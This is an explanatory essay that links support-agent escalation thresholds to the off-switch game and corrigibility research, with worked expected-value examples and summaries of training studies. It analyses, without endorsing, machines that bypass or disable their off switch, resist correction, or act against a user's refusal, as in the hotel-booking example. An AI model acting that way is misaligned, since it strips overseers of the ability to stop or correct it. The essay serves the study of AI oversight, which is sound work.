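# Support-agent escalation as a small-scale model of AI deference to human oversight

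## Two situations in which a machine can hand a decision to a person

A customer-support agent is a language-model program that talks with a company's customers, looks up their orders and, in some firms, changes those orders or issues refunds. It can usually also transfer the conversation to a member of staff, which the industry calls a handoff. Escalation is a broader term that also covers transferring a single decision. The off-switch game, which comes from research on the safety of advanced AI, is a small mathematical model of a machine that may carry out a plan or let a human stop it. In both settings, a machine must choose between going ahead and letting a person decide.

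### A disputed refund

A customer of an online shop writes that a 50-dollar blender arrived with a cracked jar and asks for a refund. The shop refunds damaged goods reported within thirty days, but the parcel came thirty-two days ago. The customer replies that they complained in the second week and that an employee promised a refund then.

The agent starts with routine steps, much like those in the retail rules of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models as service agents. It first establishes who the customer is, by email address or by name and postcode, and may then discuss the order. Before it changes anything in the database, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. Suppose these steps go smoothly. The order is real and the delivery date is as stated, but the file has no note of an earlier complaint, which could mean that the customer made it up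 or that the employee forgot to record it.

The agent can now pay the refund, decline it and close the case, or escalate. In *τ-Voice* (2026), which uses much the same retail rules for spoken conversations, escalation is a tool call followed by a fixed message asking the customer to hold for a human agent. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* adds that the transcript, the account history, the actions already taken and the reason for the transfer should be sent with the case. Otherwise the customer has to explain everything again.

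The *τ-bench* rule is to transfer the customer if and only if the request falls outside the scope of the agent's actions. That settles cases where the agent lacks the authority. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), for example, the agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but the customer demands far more than the limit. A larger refund needs approval from the finance department, and no such approval exists. A reply fails the test if it promises the refund or falsely claims that the agent has passed the request to Finance. In the blender case, by contrast, the agent has the tool and knows the policy but doesn't know whether the customer complained in time, and a rule about scope gives little help with that.

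### Reward and expected value

Suppose, for illustration, that paying a refund that is due is worth 10 to the shop because it keeps a customer, paying one that is not due costs the shop 50, and closing the case without paying is worth 0. Escalating subtracts 5 for the employee's time, but the employee always finds out whether the refund is due and pays only if it is.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent puts the chance that the refund is due at 80 percent, paying has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. Escalating has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 5 = 3, so the agent should escalate. At 95 percent, paying has an expected value of 7 and escalating 4.5, so the agent should pay. The escalation threshold is the probability of being right below which the agent does better to escalate, and here it lies between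 80 and 95 percent.

A language model does not have these numbers by default, but developers can add them through reinforcement learning. In this form of training, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns only from the score, so if the score leaves out something the developers care about, nothing in the training pushes the model toward it.

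Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained a support agent in this way at the Chinese company Meituan, using a food-delivery setting. The agent talks with a simulated customer, a language model playing a persona, which gives a satisfaction score at the end. Another model scores the agent's conduct at each turn, and the training subtracts a penalty from these scores whenever the agent takes an expensive action such as paying compensation. The penalty rises while average spending exceeds a set budget and can fall again afterwards. The agent learns to maximise the expected total reward, which is the sum over a whole conversation, averaged over the ways the conversation might go. An escalation charge would work in the same way, subtracting an amount from the reward each time the agent escalates.

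Training can penalise handoffs without subtracting reward for them. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that now answers live questions about a company's referral programme. During training, the model made eight attempts at each past conversation, and attempts that scored above the group's average became more likely. A handoff earned no reward unless the customer's latest message matched a pattern of words for wanting a human operator, or the case needed nothing from the company's knowledge base and none of the eight attempts had consulted the customer's records. Even a permitted handoff earned less if another attempt in the group had produced a higher-scoring written reply. An agent that hands off outside those conditions therefore gives up whatever reward an answer would have earned.

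The trained model gave a written answer in 88.9 percent of 500 test conversations that human operators had originally handled, up from 72.3 percent before training. The share of answers that an automatic judge flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules fell from 68.6 to 8.6 percent. The reward had many parts besides the handoff rule, so the whole change can't be attributed to that rule.

### What support firms count

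Employees cost money, so firms have a reason to want fewer escalations. The usual measure is containment, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. Atlassian, which sells customer-service software, calls containment a great measure from an economic perspective but notes that it doesn't show whether customers got the help they needed. Resolution, the share of customers whose problem the service solved, measures that. Salesforce's *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia* similarly treats containment as a measure of efficiency and resolution as a measure of effectiveness. It also warns buyers that most platforms have their own definition of resolution, and that "handled by AI" may include cases that the AI attempted and then passed to a human.

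The definitions differ because resolution is hard to observe. Few customers write back to confirm that their problem was solved, but Intercom, the company behind a support agent called Fin, still has to decide when to bill. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives a price of 0.99 dollars per resolution, which means that the customer asks for no further help after the last AI answer. Under the definitions on Fin's website, 24 hours of silence after an answer counts as a resolution, but silence after a clarifying question does not. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom takes the resolution off the bill. For telephone calls, Intercom counts a resolution when the caller has heard at least one answer and the call then ends for any reason. It does not charge when the caller asks for a person.

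In the blender case, the agent declines the refund, and the customer gives up and buys the next blender elsewhere. The shop's figures show the conversation as contained and, a day later, as resolved. Such pricing doesn't always work against escalation, because the client pays the same 0.99 dollars for a handoff it has deliberately built into a Fin procedure. A vendor's prices also affect the model only through what developers then choose to train for, and are not themselves the model's reward.

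An agent can also achieve high containment without shutting people out. In an eight-day randomised test against an older scripted bot, the agent that Stoianov and colleagues trained raised the share of conversations closed without a human from 63.3 to 80.8 percent. They note that a closed conversation is not necessarily a resolved one, so they also tracked how many customers made contact again within 48 hours. That figure fell from 34.1 to 28.9 percent, whereas one would expect it to rise if the agent had been shutting people out.

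A support case can be closed without being solved, even when people handle it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 680,676 support chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Fewer than a tenth were of a kind the AI could take on. In 43 percent of all chats, the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

### The off-switch setting

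*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models one machine, one human and one proposed action. The action has a positive or negative value to the human. The human knows this value, but the machine has only a belief about it. The machine moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, which leaves the human no chance to intervene (a bypass). It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets the machine proceed or switches it off.

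In the blender case, acting is paying the refund, switching off is closing the case, and waiting is escalating. The machine's only aim in the game is the human's payoff, whatever that turns out to be. Researchers call this kind of game an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a machine never does worse by waiting, provided the human chooses well.

The model grew out of a worry about machines that take their goal as given. Such a machine cannot achieve anything once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid the switch, even if it has no survival instinct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) adds that resisting shutdown and resisting change are closely tied, because people can alter a machine while it is off. The technical term for accepting correction is corrigibility. If a shop can no longer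 correct its refund agent, it loses some money. Safety researchers are concerned about far more capable systems, whose mistakes people may be unable to undo unless the system lets them.

How strong this worry should be is disputed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is a setback for any agent that regards its goal as settled, whatever that goal is. The paper accepts that the argument fails for an agent that has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and correctly sees humans as the source of that goal. It finds that no result yet establishes whether training tends to produce agents that guard their goals or agents that welcome correction.

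Deference, which means letting a human approve, correct or stop an action beforehand, can also be required when the machine believes it understands the matter better than the human does. Critch and Krueger (2020) include such cases in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, and compare them to a doctor who is sure that a patient should have an anaesthetic but still may not slip it in with the other medicines. They also see a danger in deference: if the system running a city's electrical grid deferred to a single person on whether to shut down, many people could suffer. A support desk mostly needs a milder form of deference, in which the agent escalates when it is unsure.

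### Matching the parts

| Part | Refund case | Off-switch game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The support program | The robot |
| Overseer | The employee who receives the case | The human at the switch |
| Acting | Paying the refund | Carrying out the action at once |
| Asking | Escalating | Announcing the action and waiting |
| Stopping | Closing the case unpaid | Switching itself off |
| Cost of asking | Employee's time (5 in the example) | None in the original game |
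| Cost of error | A refund that is not due (50) | The harm from an action the human would have stopped |

Some entries fit better than others. The human in the game both benefits from the action and controls the switch, whereas the refund involves a customer, a shop and an employee whose interests differ. Escalation also doesn't always begin with the agent. On Taobao, a monitoring algorithm escalated chats when it detected a frustrated customer or a technical problem the AI couldn't handle, and supervisors could also take over on their own judgement.

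Hardly anyone has drawn the comparison. Wängberg and colleagues come closest in general terms. They treat the game as covering every case in which an agent may leave a choice to a person, but they do not discuss customer service. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a commercial case, in which a designer programs a robot for a customer not yet known. The designer knows from something like market research how preferences vary across customers, and the robot gets a rough reading of its own customer's preferences. Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants would make it more willing to wait but less useful to the customer. In this case, however, the customer controls the off switch, and waiting has no downside.

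*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds the missing penalties for asking and overseeing. Its agent chooses at every step between "play" and "ask", and its tests use a grid world and software tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) takes a business perspective and applies separate penalties for interrupting a person and for the time the answer takes. It cites the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose support agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when it is short of staff. Its survey of earlier research does not mention the off-switch game. The full comparison is therefore a synthesis, and any step without a named source is a derivation rather than a published result.

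The comparison raises two questions. The first is what penalizing a support agent for escalating can teach us about how machines come to avoid oversight, given that the firm sets the penalty and can observe how the agent responds. The second is how far the comparison holds when more is at stake than a blender and the machine might have reason to get around its overseer.

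## How a support agent's escalation is priced

Suppose each escalation costs a firm $6 (c) in staff time, and each wrong answer costs it $40 (w) in unwarranted refunds or lost customers. The agent's answer is right with probability p, and a right answer costs nothing. Assume for now that the person who receives the case never makes a mistake.

### The threshold

An agent that answers is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. Escalating costs c whatever the truth turns out to be. The agent should therefore escalate when

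c < (1 − p)w

Dividing both sides by w and rearranging gives a condition on p:

p < 1 − c/w

If an escalation costs c = 6 dollars and a wrong answer costs w = 40 dollars, the agent should escalate when p, its probability of being right, is below 1 − c/w = 0.85. At p = 0.80, answering has an expected cost of 0.20 × 40 = 8 dollars, so the agent should escalate for 6 dollars instead. At p = 0.90, the expected cost of answering falls to 4 dollars, so the agent should answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, provided that the agent is well calibrated and an error costs more than an escalation. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a firm with 60-cent escalations and 4-dollar errors would also use 0.85.

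In the blender case, escalating cost 5 and paying a refund that was not due cost 50, so the threshold for paying is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. Wrongly declining a refund cost the shop only 10, the value of keeping the customer, so the threshold for declining is 1 − 5/10 = 0.50. The agent should pay when it is at least 90 percent sure that the refund is due, decline when it is at least 50 percent sure that it is not, and escalate in between. If 10 is too low a figure for the harm a wrong refusal does to the customer, the agent will refuse too many people without escalating.

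Employees make mistakes too. Let q be the probability that the person gets the case right. Escalating now costs c plus the person's own expected loss, (1 − q)w, and the agent should escalate only when its expected loss is larger than that sum:

(1 − p)w > (1 − q)w + c, or p < q − c/w

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives this threshold for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one, and the algebra is the same for a human helper. Stoianov and colleagues checked a sample of support employees' replies and estimated that at most about 5 percent contained errors. With q = 0.95, the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.80. An agent that is 82 percent sure should then answer, because the expected cost is 7.20 dollars for answering and 8 dollars for escalating.

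Shaikh assumes that the helper is equally reliable whatever the agent knows about the case. That is doubtful at a support desk, where an employee also has to guess when a note is missing from the file. If employees settle such disputes correctly only 70 percent of the time, the threshold for those disputes is 0.55.

### Wrong confidence and wrong charges

The agent can only estimate p. Suppose its estimate is always too high by μ. The agent then escalates when p + μ is below the threshold, so its real threshold for p is 1 − c/w − μ. With μ = 0.10, the threshold of 0.85 becomes 0.75. If the true probability is 0.78, the agent estimates 0.88 and answers at an expected cost of 8.80 dollars instead of escalating for 6. An underconfident agent has a negative μ and escalates too often.

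DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. How fast it grows depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, overconfidence of μ costs an average of wμ²/2 per case, so doubling the bias from 0.10 to 0.20 quadruples the cost from 20 to 80 cents. A firm that knows μ can cancel it by raising the threshold by the same amount, but only if the bias is constant. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, the direction of the bias changed with the model and the task.

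Charging the agent the wrong amount for an escalation has the same effect as a wrong probability estimate. If the firm subtracts k from the agent's reward for each escalation when the person's time costs c, the agent's threshold is 1 − k/w instead of 1 − c/w. Charging 12 dollars instead of 6 lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70, so the agent escalates the same cases it would if it were overconfident by 0.15. Someone who sees only which cases the agent escalates cannot tell whether it is overcharged or overconfident.

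### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule is much older than language models. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections for a pattern recogniser that may decline to classify an input. Statisticians call this the reject option. The recogniser declines when the probability it assigns to the most likely class is below a threshold that depends on the penalty for declining. The rule assumes this penalty is fixed and doesn't specify who handles the rejected input.

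When an automated system at a call centre escalates a call, a person has to take it, and that person may be busy. In *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, Paek and Horvitz (2004) combined a model that predicts when an automated call is about to fail with a queueing model of call volume and service time. Their cost-benefit rule was meant to replace the ad hoc rules that telephone systems used to transfer callers to operators. In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) applied decision theory to callers waiting for a receptionist and showed how the best time to transfer a caller changes with the competence of the dialogue system.

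Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, trains a classifier together with the rule for passing cases to an expert. The classifier can then specialise in the cases where the expert is weak, since it will pass on the others anyway. The count of errors and deferrals is hard to minimise directly because it jumps from one whole number to the next, which leaves no slope for a training algorithm to follow. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag gave a smooth substitute and proved that minimising it leads, with enough data, to the best combination of classifier and deferral rule.

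*PACT* (2026), a study of robots that ask people for help, uses a simple loss in this tradition. The loss always includes the cost of asking times the probability that the robot asks. If the robot would go wrong without asking, the loss also includes the cost of an error times the probability that the robot doesn't ask. Training on this loss favours asking whenever the chance of error exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error, which is again the condition 1 − p > c/w.

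Researchers on customer chat have studied the same trade-off. In *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog with Maximal User Task Success*, Rajendran, Ganhotra and Polymenakos (2019) built a trainable dialogue system that aims to complete the user's task, transferring to a human agent when necessary while keeping the load on those agents low. They tested it on simulated dialogues in which users behave in new ways. *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (2022) treats the problem as prediction. Its model labels points in a dialogue as normal or transferable, and is also trained to estimate the dialogue's labour cost.

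### A reward for the whole conversation

A language-model agent acts many times in one conversation, and training can score the conversation as a whole. A simple reward, constructed here to match the costs above, is

R = 10S − 30E − 6H

S is 1 if the agent or an employee solves the customer's problem. E is 1 if the agent gives a wrong answer, and H is the number of escalations. A right answer earns 10, an escalation that an employee resolves earns 10 − 6 = 4, and a wrong answer that leaves the problem unsolved earns −30. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 40, so the threshold is again 1 − 6/40 = 0.85.

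The effective penalty for escalating depends on how S is defined. A firm that cares mainly about containment might set S to 1 only when the agent solves the problem alone. An escalation then scores −6 even if the employee satisfies the customer completely. Answering has an expected score of 10p − 30(1 − p), which is more than −6 when p exceeds 0.60. The stated penalty is still 6, but by escalating the agent also gives up the 10 points for a solved problem, so the effective penalty is 16.

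An agent that isn't penalized for escalating has an incentive to pass on every case with the slightest doubt. Gao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they removed the cost term from the training of their food-delivery agent, which then raised customer satisfaction by handing out too much compensation.

*History Matters* (2026) uses a reward of nearly this form to train language models to pass mathematics problems to one another. A correct answer earns 1, minus the cost of the model that solves the problem and a fee of 5 percent of that cost for each handoff. A problem still unsolved after three attempts incurs a penalty of 1. No people take part, so the fee doesn't represent anyone's time.

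### How training turns the charge into behaviour

The agent doesn't need the formula for the threshold. Stoianov and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, which compares several attempts at the same conversation. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative.

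Suppose the agent attempts a case eight times, and its answers to that case are right three times in four. It answers in four of the attempts, getting three right, and escalates in the other four. The table shows the advantages under the reward above, first with the charge of 6 and then with a charge of 12.

| | Charge of 6 | Charge of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the eight attempts | 2 | −1 |
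| Advantage of each right answer | +8 | +11 |
| Advantage of the wrong answer | −32 | −29 |
| Advantage of each escalation | +2 | −1 |
| Total for answering | −8 | +4 |
| Total for escalating | +8 | −4 |

In cases like this one, training with the lower charge makes the model more likely to escalate, and training with the higher charge makes it more likely to answer. This matches the thresholds, since p is 0.75, which is below 0.85 and above 0.70. Over thousands of conversations, the model learns to answer the kinds of cases where answering has earned more reward than escalating, even if it never states a probability.

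The comparison requires some attempts that escalate and some that don't. If the model escalates in only 2 percent of attempts, about 15 percent of groups of eight contain an escalation. The other 85 percent provide no evidence that an employee would have done better. If the charge is too high for a while, the agent can therefore be slow to start escalating again after the firm lowers it.

*Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) tested different charges for asking a human expert. In its experiment, a controller oversees a group of language models and can either copy one of their answers or ask the expert. A moderate charge removed unnecessary requests while performance stayed competitive. A larger charge reduced requests further but risked lowering accuracy, as one would expect once the charge exceeds the value of the expert's help.

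### Trying again before escalating

So far the agent has had one chance to choose. In a real conversation it can also ask a question, look something up or suggest another fix, and escalate later if that fails. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop, by answering or escalating, or to spend time and effort learning more.

Suppose the agent is 80 percent sure, and the costs are 6 and 40 dollars as before. Answering costs 8 dollars on average and escalating costs 6, so with a single choice the agent should escalate. Now let it ask the customer one more question, at a cost of 1 dollar in time and patience. With a probability of two thirds the reply raises its confidence to 95 percent, and otherwise the reply lowers it to 50 percent. After the good reply it answers, at an expected cost of 2 dollars, and after the bad one it escalates for 6.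 The total is

1 + (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 6) = 4.33 dollars

which beats escalating at once. On average the question leaves the agent's confidence where it was, at 80 percent. It helps because the agent can act differently after each reply. Before the cost of asking, this saves 2.67 dollars, which is the value of information here.

Shaikh solves the general problem by working backwards from the last possible step. At each earlier step, the agent compares the cost of escalating with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of choosing well afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent's signals are independent of one another given whether the attempt will succeed. Under that assumption, the best policy is a threshold on p that may differ from step to step, and at the last step it is q − c/w, as in the single choice. In a trial with two coding models, handing over partway through gave better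 results for the same cost than judging finished answers. But the trial used a constant threshold, so only the proof and a simulation support the changing one.

Shaikh's model also assumes that the helper is as likely to succeed late as early, which looks wrong for customer service. Wang and colleagues compared different kinds of escalation on Taobao. When an employee took over because a question was beyond the AI's abilities, repeat contacts and customer ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those in chats that people had handled throughout. When the monitoring algorithm escalated because the customer was already frustrated or sceptical, the employee did much less to restore the quality of the service. Frustration was not randomly assigned, and the frustrated customers may have had harder problems to begin with. Still, the pattern suggests that a failed attempt can make a later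 escalation worth less. In the example above, the agent should escalate immediately if asking the extra question adds more than 5 dollars of damage to the cases that it escalates afterwards.

A longer conversation also makes p harder to estimate. Suppose the agent has five steps to complete and is right 95 percent of the time at each. The whole task succeeds 95 percent of the time if the errors always occur together, but only 75 percent if they never coincide. The threshold of 0.85 lies between the two, so even perfect calibration at every step doesn't settle whether to escalate. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the general point with a different counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They also measured confidence in real runs of up to 50 steps with four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only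 the step number, and averaging over whole runs could hide overconfidence that appeared late.

### Support agents in use

Public accounts of working support agents describe rewards that resemble the conversation reward but don't include all of it. The closest is the one Stoianov and colleagues used to train an agent for a referral programme, although it scores a single reply. A written answer gets between 0 and 1, and a handoff outside the permitted conditions gets 0, so even the worst answer does at least as well as such a handoff. Outside those conditions the escalation threshold is in effect zero, and no amount of doubt makes a handoff the better choice. The agent can still express doubt in writing, since an honest refusal can earn partial credit when the request is unanswerable.

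The results fit this. Handoffs, clarifying questions and exits to the general menu together made up only 11.1 percent of the reward-trained agent's outcomes in the test conversations. A version trained to imitate a stronger model handed off in 11 percent of conversations and exited in another 22.9 percent. An automatic judge found that the reward-trained agent addressed the customer's need in 71.5 percent of cases, against 80.4 percent for the imitator. The judge checks for ignored requests for a human, but also for irrelevant answers and unneeded questions, so the lower score doesn't show that the agent was keeping customers away from the staff.

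In the live test, employees spent 30 percent less time per customer than with the older bot, and customers asked for a person in 11.7 percent of conversations, about as often as before. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7 percent of 722 conversation segments. A threshold near zero did little visible harm here, perhaps because the agent only gives information and cannot change a customer's account, which keeps w small.

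The reward determined which way the agent was pushed. In an earlier variant, Stoianov and colleagues rewarded only factual accuracy, which made it safest for the agent to say little or pass the customer on. The agent gave fewer written answers than under rewards that also counted coverage, and a smaller share of all its outcomes, including handoffs and questions, addressed the customer's need.

Other developers at the same company kept the decision to escalate out of the reward. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates the software employees use. One model proposes the next action. A second model, the critic, scores how likely that action is to be right, based on training on employees' past approvals and corrections. If an important action scores below a threshold,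 an employee takes over. The system completed 45 percent of sessions without an employee and cut average working time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds, with no significant change in how accurately it resolved cases.

The developers set this threshold to meet a target, for example that employees would have accepted 90 percent of the important actions that the critic lets through. This target describes the average approved action, whereas 1 − c/w applies to the most doubtful action that the agent may still take. If the probabilities of the approved actions are spread evenly between the threshold and 1, a threshold of 0.80 is enough to give an average of 0.90. The firm then behaves as if an error cost five times as much as an escalation, not ten times as the 90 percent might suggest. The critic's training signal is also noisy, because 37 percent of employees' rejections came from personal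 preference or concerned optional steps.

Fixed rules can make the escalation decision instead of the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system for a financial platform in which a language model interprets the request and may propose a handoff, but ordinary program code decides whether it happens. The code counts clarifying questions and requests for a person, and resets the counts when the customer changes the subject. It also limits how often the agent may ask for clarification, and does not transfer a customer because of a single keyword. Wu and colleagues treat the exact limits as settings of the live service and do not test them.

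The developers trained the model that makes the final selection on 117 pairs of better and worse decisions, none of which rewards or penalises a handoff. The pairs all concern choosing the right help article or choosing between an article and a clarifying question. With this training and a better ranking of articles, the share of 200 test sessions in which every turn was correct rose from 86.5 to 92.5 percent. After launch, reviewers judged 89.52 percent of 1,508 sessions accurate, compared with 79 percent of an equal number from the older system. The two systems' sessions came from different entry points and were not randomly assigned, and the figures don't measure whether the system escalated the right cases.

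Handoffs in this system also produce feedback, whose value c does not include. The employee who receives a case sees the agent's attempted response and the articles it found, and can mark which article would have solved the problem. The developers use these marks to improve the system. If a mark saves 2 dollars in later errors, a 6-dollar escalation has a net cost of 4 dollars, and the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.90. A charge based on staff time alone would make the agent escalate too little, and the firm would lose some of the corrections it could learn from.

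## Why uncertainty about what people want makes a machine defer

A support agent escalates because of two penalties the firm sets, one for using an employee's time and one for giving a wrong answer. The off-switch game has no such penalties, and the machine waits for the human only if waiting makes the outcome better for the human on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when such a machine would leave its off switch alone without a special rule telling it to.

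### The incentive to wait

Let U be the value of the proposed action to the human, who can't simply write it down for the machine. The human and the machine share the same payoffs.

| Machine's move | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the machine off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice affects the outcome only if the machine waits for it. The machine counts as acting at once if it keeps the human out of the decision in any way, such as by disabling the off switch first.

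Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, a human who chooses well allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of the other two options, which here is 8 − 4 = 4.

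Theorem 1 of the paper is that Δ is never negative when the human always chooses well. Such a human turns every U into the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

E means expected value. The left-hand side is the value of waiting, and the right-hand sides are the values of acting and switching off, so waiting is never worse than either.

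The advantage of waiting over acting is the expected harm that the human prevents, which is 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the example. The advantage of waiting over switching off is the expected benefit that the human allows, 0.8 × 10 = 8. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful.

Even slight doubt is enough to make the machine wait. If it is 99 percent sure that the action is worth +10, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9. But Δ has shrunk to 0.2, so a penalty above 0.2 for asking would make the machine act. At 100 percent, Δ is zero and the machine has no reason to prefer either move.

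### What the human's answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent choosing by expected value never expects to do worse by learning something before it decides, provided that getting the information uses up nothing it values. Without more information, the machine in the example acts, with an expected value of 4. If it could learn whether U is positive, it would act if so and stop if not, raising the expected value to 8. A human who chooses well makes the same choices for the machine, so the value of the information is 4, the same as Δ.

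The machine gains by waiting only if the human's answer depends on U. Suppose the human approves 70 percent of proposals regardless of what they are worth. Waiting then yields 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than the 4 the machine expects from acting. With any fixed approval rate, waiting yields that fraction of E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. The machine therefore has a reason to wait only if it treats a press of the switch as evidence that the action was bad, rather than as random noise.

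Good's theorem also rests on assumptions about the agent, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that AI systems will meet them. An agent that follows a decision theory giving extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Many people choose this way, so designers might want machines that do the same. The theorem also assumes the agent is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Following the rules of probability exactly takes too much computation for many realistic problems, and any physical machine can malfunction, so a sensible machine would allow for some chance of updating badly. Neth argues that any such chance, however small, makes it rational to refuse information in some situation. This removes the guarantee that a machine will defer, but doesn't show how often it would face such a situation.

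### An overseer who makes mistakes

Overseers sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones, even when they know as much as the machine. Wängberg and colleagues model these errors in standard game theory by treating the human as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for them. The machine doesn't know which kind of player it faces, so its best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the probabilities that the human decides correctly when it is good and when it is bad.

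Suppose the human wrongly stops a good action with probability f and wrongly allows a bad one with probability g. In the +10/−20 example, waiting then yields

8(1 − f) − 4g

If both error rates are 10 percent, waiting yields 6.8, still well above the 4 from acting. If the rates are equal, the machine stops deferring once they exceed one third. When the machine's proposals are usually good, an overcautious overseer weakens its incentive to defer more than a lax one does. An overseer who stops half of all good actions but never allows a bad one lowers the value of waiting to 4, no better than acting, while one who allows half of all bad actions but never stops a good one lowers it only to 6.

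Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a particular pattern of error, in which people are more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows the action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. At β = 10, the human in the example allows the good action 73 percent of the time and the bad one 12 percent. Waiting yields about 5.4, so the machine defers. At β = 20 the figures are 62 and 27 percent, waiting yields 3.9, and the machine acts.

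Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait when the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here μ is the mean of the machine's belief, and σ² is the variance, which measures the machine's uncertainty. In the support example, μ stood for overconfidence instead. The slope π̇ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and E[π̇] is its average over the machine's belief. The first term is therefore large when the machine is unsure and the human's answer closely follows what the action is worth.

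C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess, either by stopping an action with a positive mean or by allowing one with a negative mean. The second term is the loss the machine would expect from being overruled if the human's choice were independent of U. If the human approves at random, E[π̇] is zero and only this loss remains.

The formula follows from a standard identity for normal distributions:

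E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π̇]

The left-hand side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the machine's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π̇] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human stops the action. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, and the human overrules the machine by allowing the action.

The belief in the +10/−20 example has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. If the belief is instead normal with the same mean and standard deviation, and the human never errs, the first term is 4.53 and the second is 1.48, so Δ is 3.05. Halving the standard deviation to 6 reduces Δ to 0.91.

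The incentive can become negative when the human is fallible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so σ is small, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so β is large. They conclude that the car should not offer the toddler a way to switch it off. But by the same calculation, a machine that wrongly judged a competent adult to be as unreliable as a toddler would also bypass the adult.

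Neth shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can stop a machine from deferring. An AI assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer always reflects her real preference, asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if her answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is lying or deceiving herself, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Rob then asks only if ε is below about 1.2 percent.

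Good's theorem still holds in this case, so listening would do no harm if Rob could hear the answer and then choose freely. With ε at 2 percent, Rob would book the hotel even after hearing a no. The no would have only about a 16 percent chance of being misleading, but a booking that Alice wants gains 45 on average, and one she doesn't want loses only 5. Deferring means giving up the freedom to act against the answer, so a machine can value information and still refuse to let the human decide.

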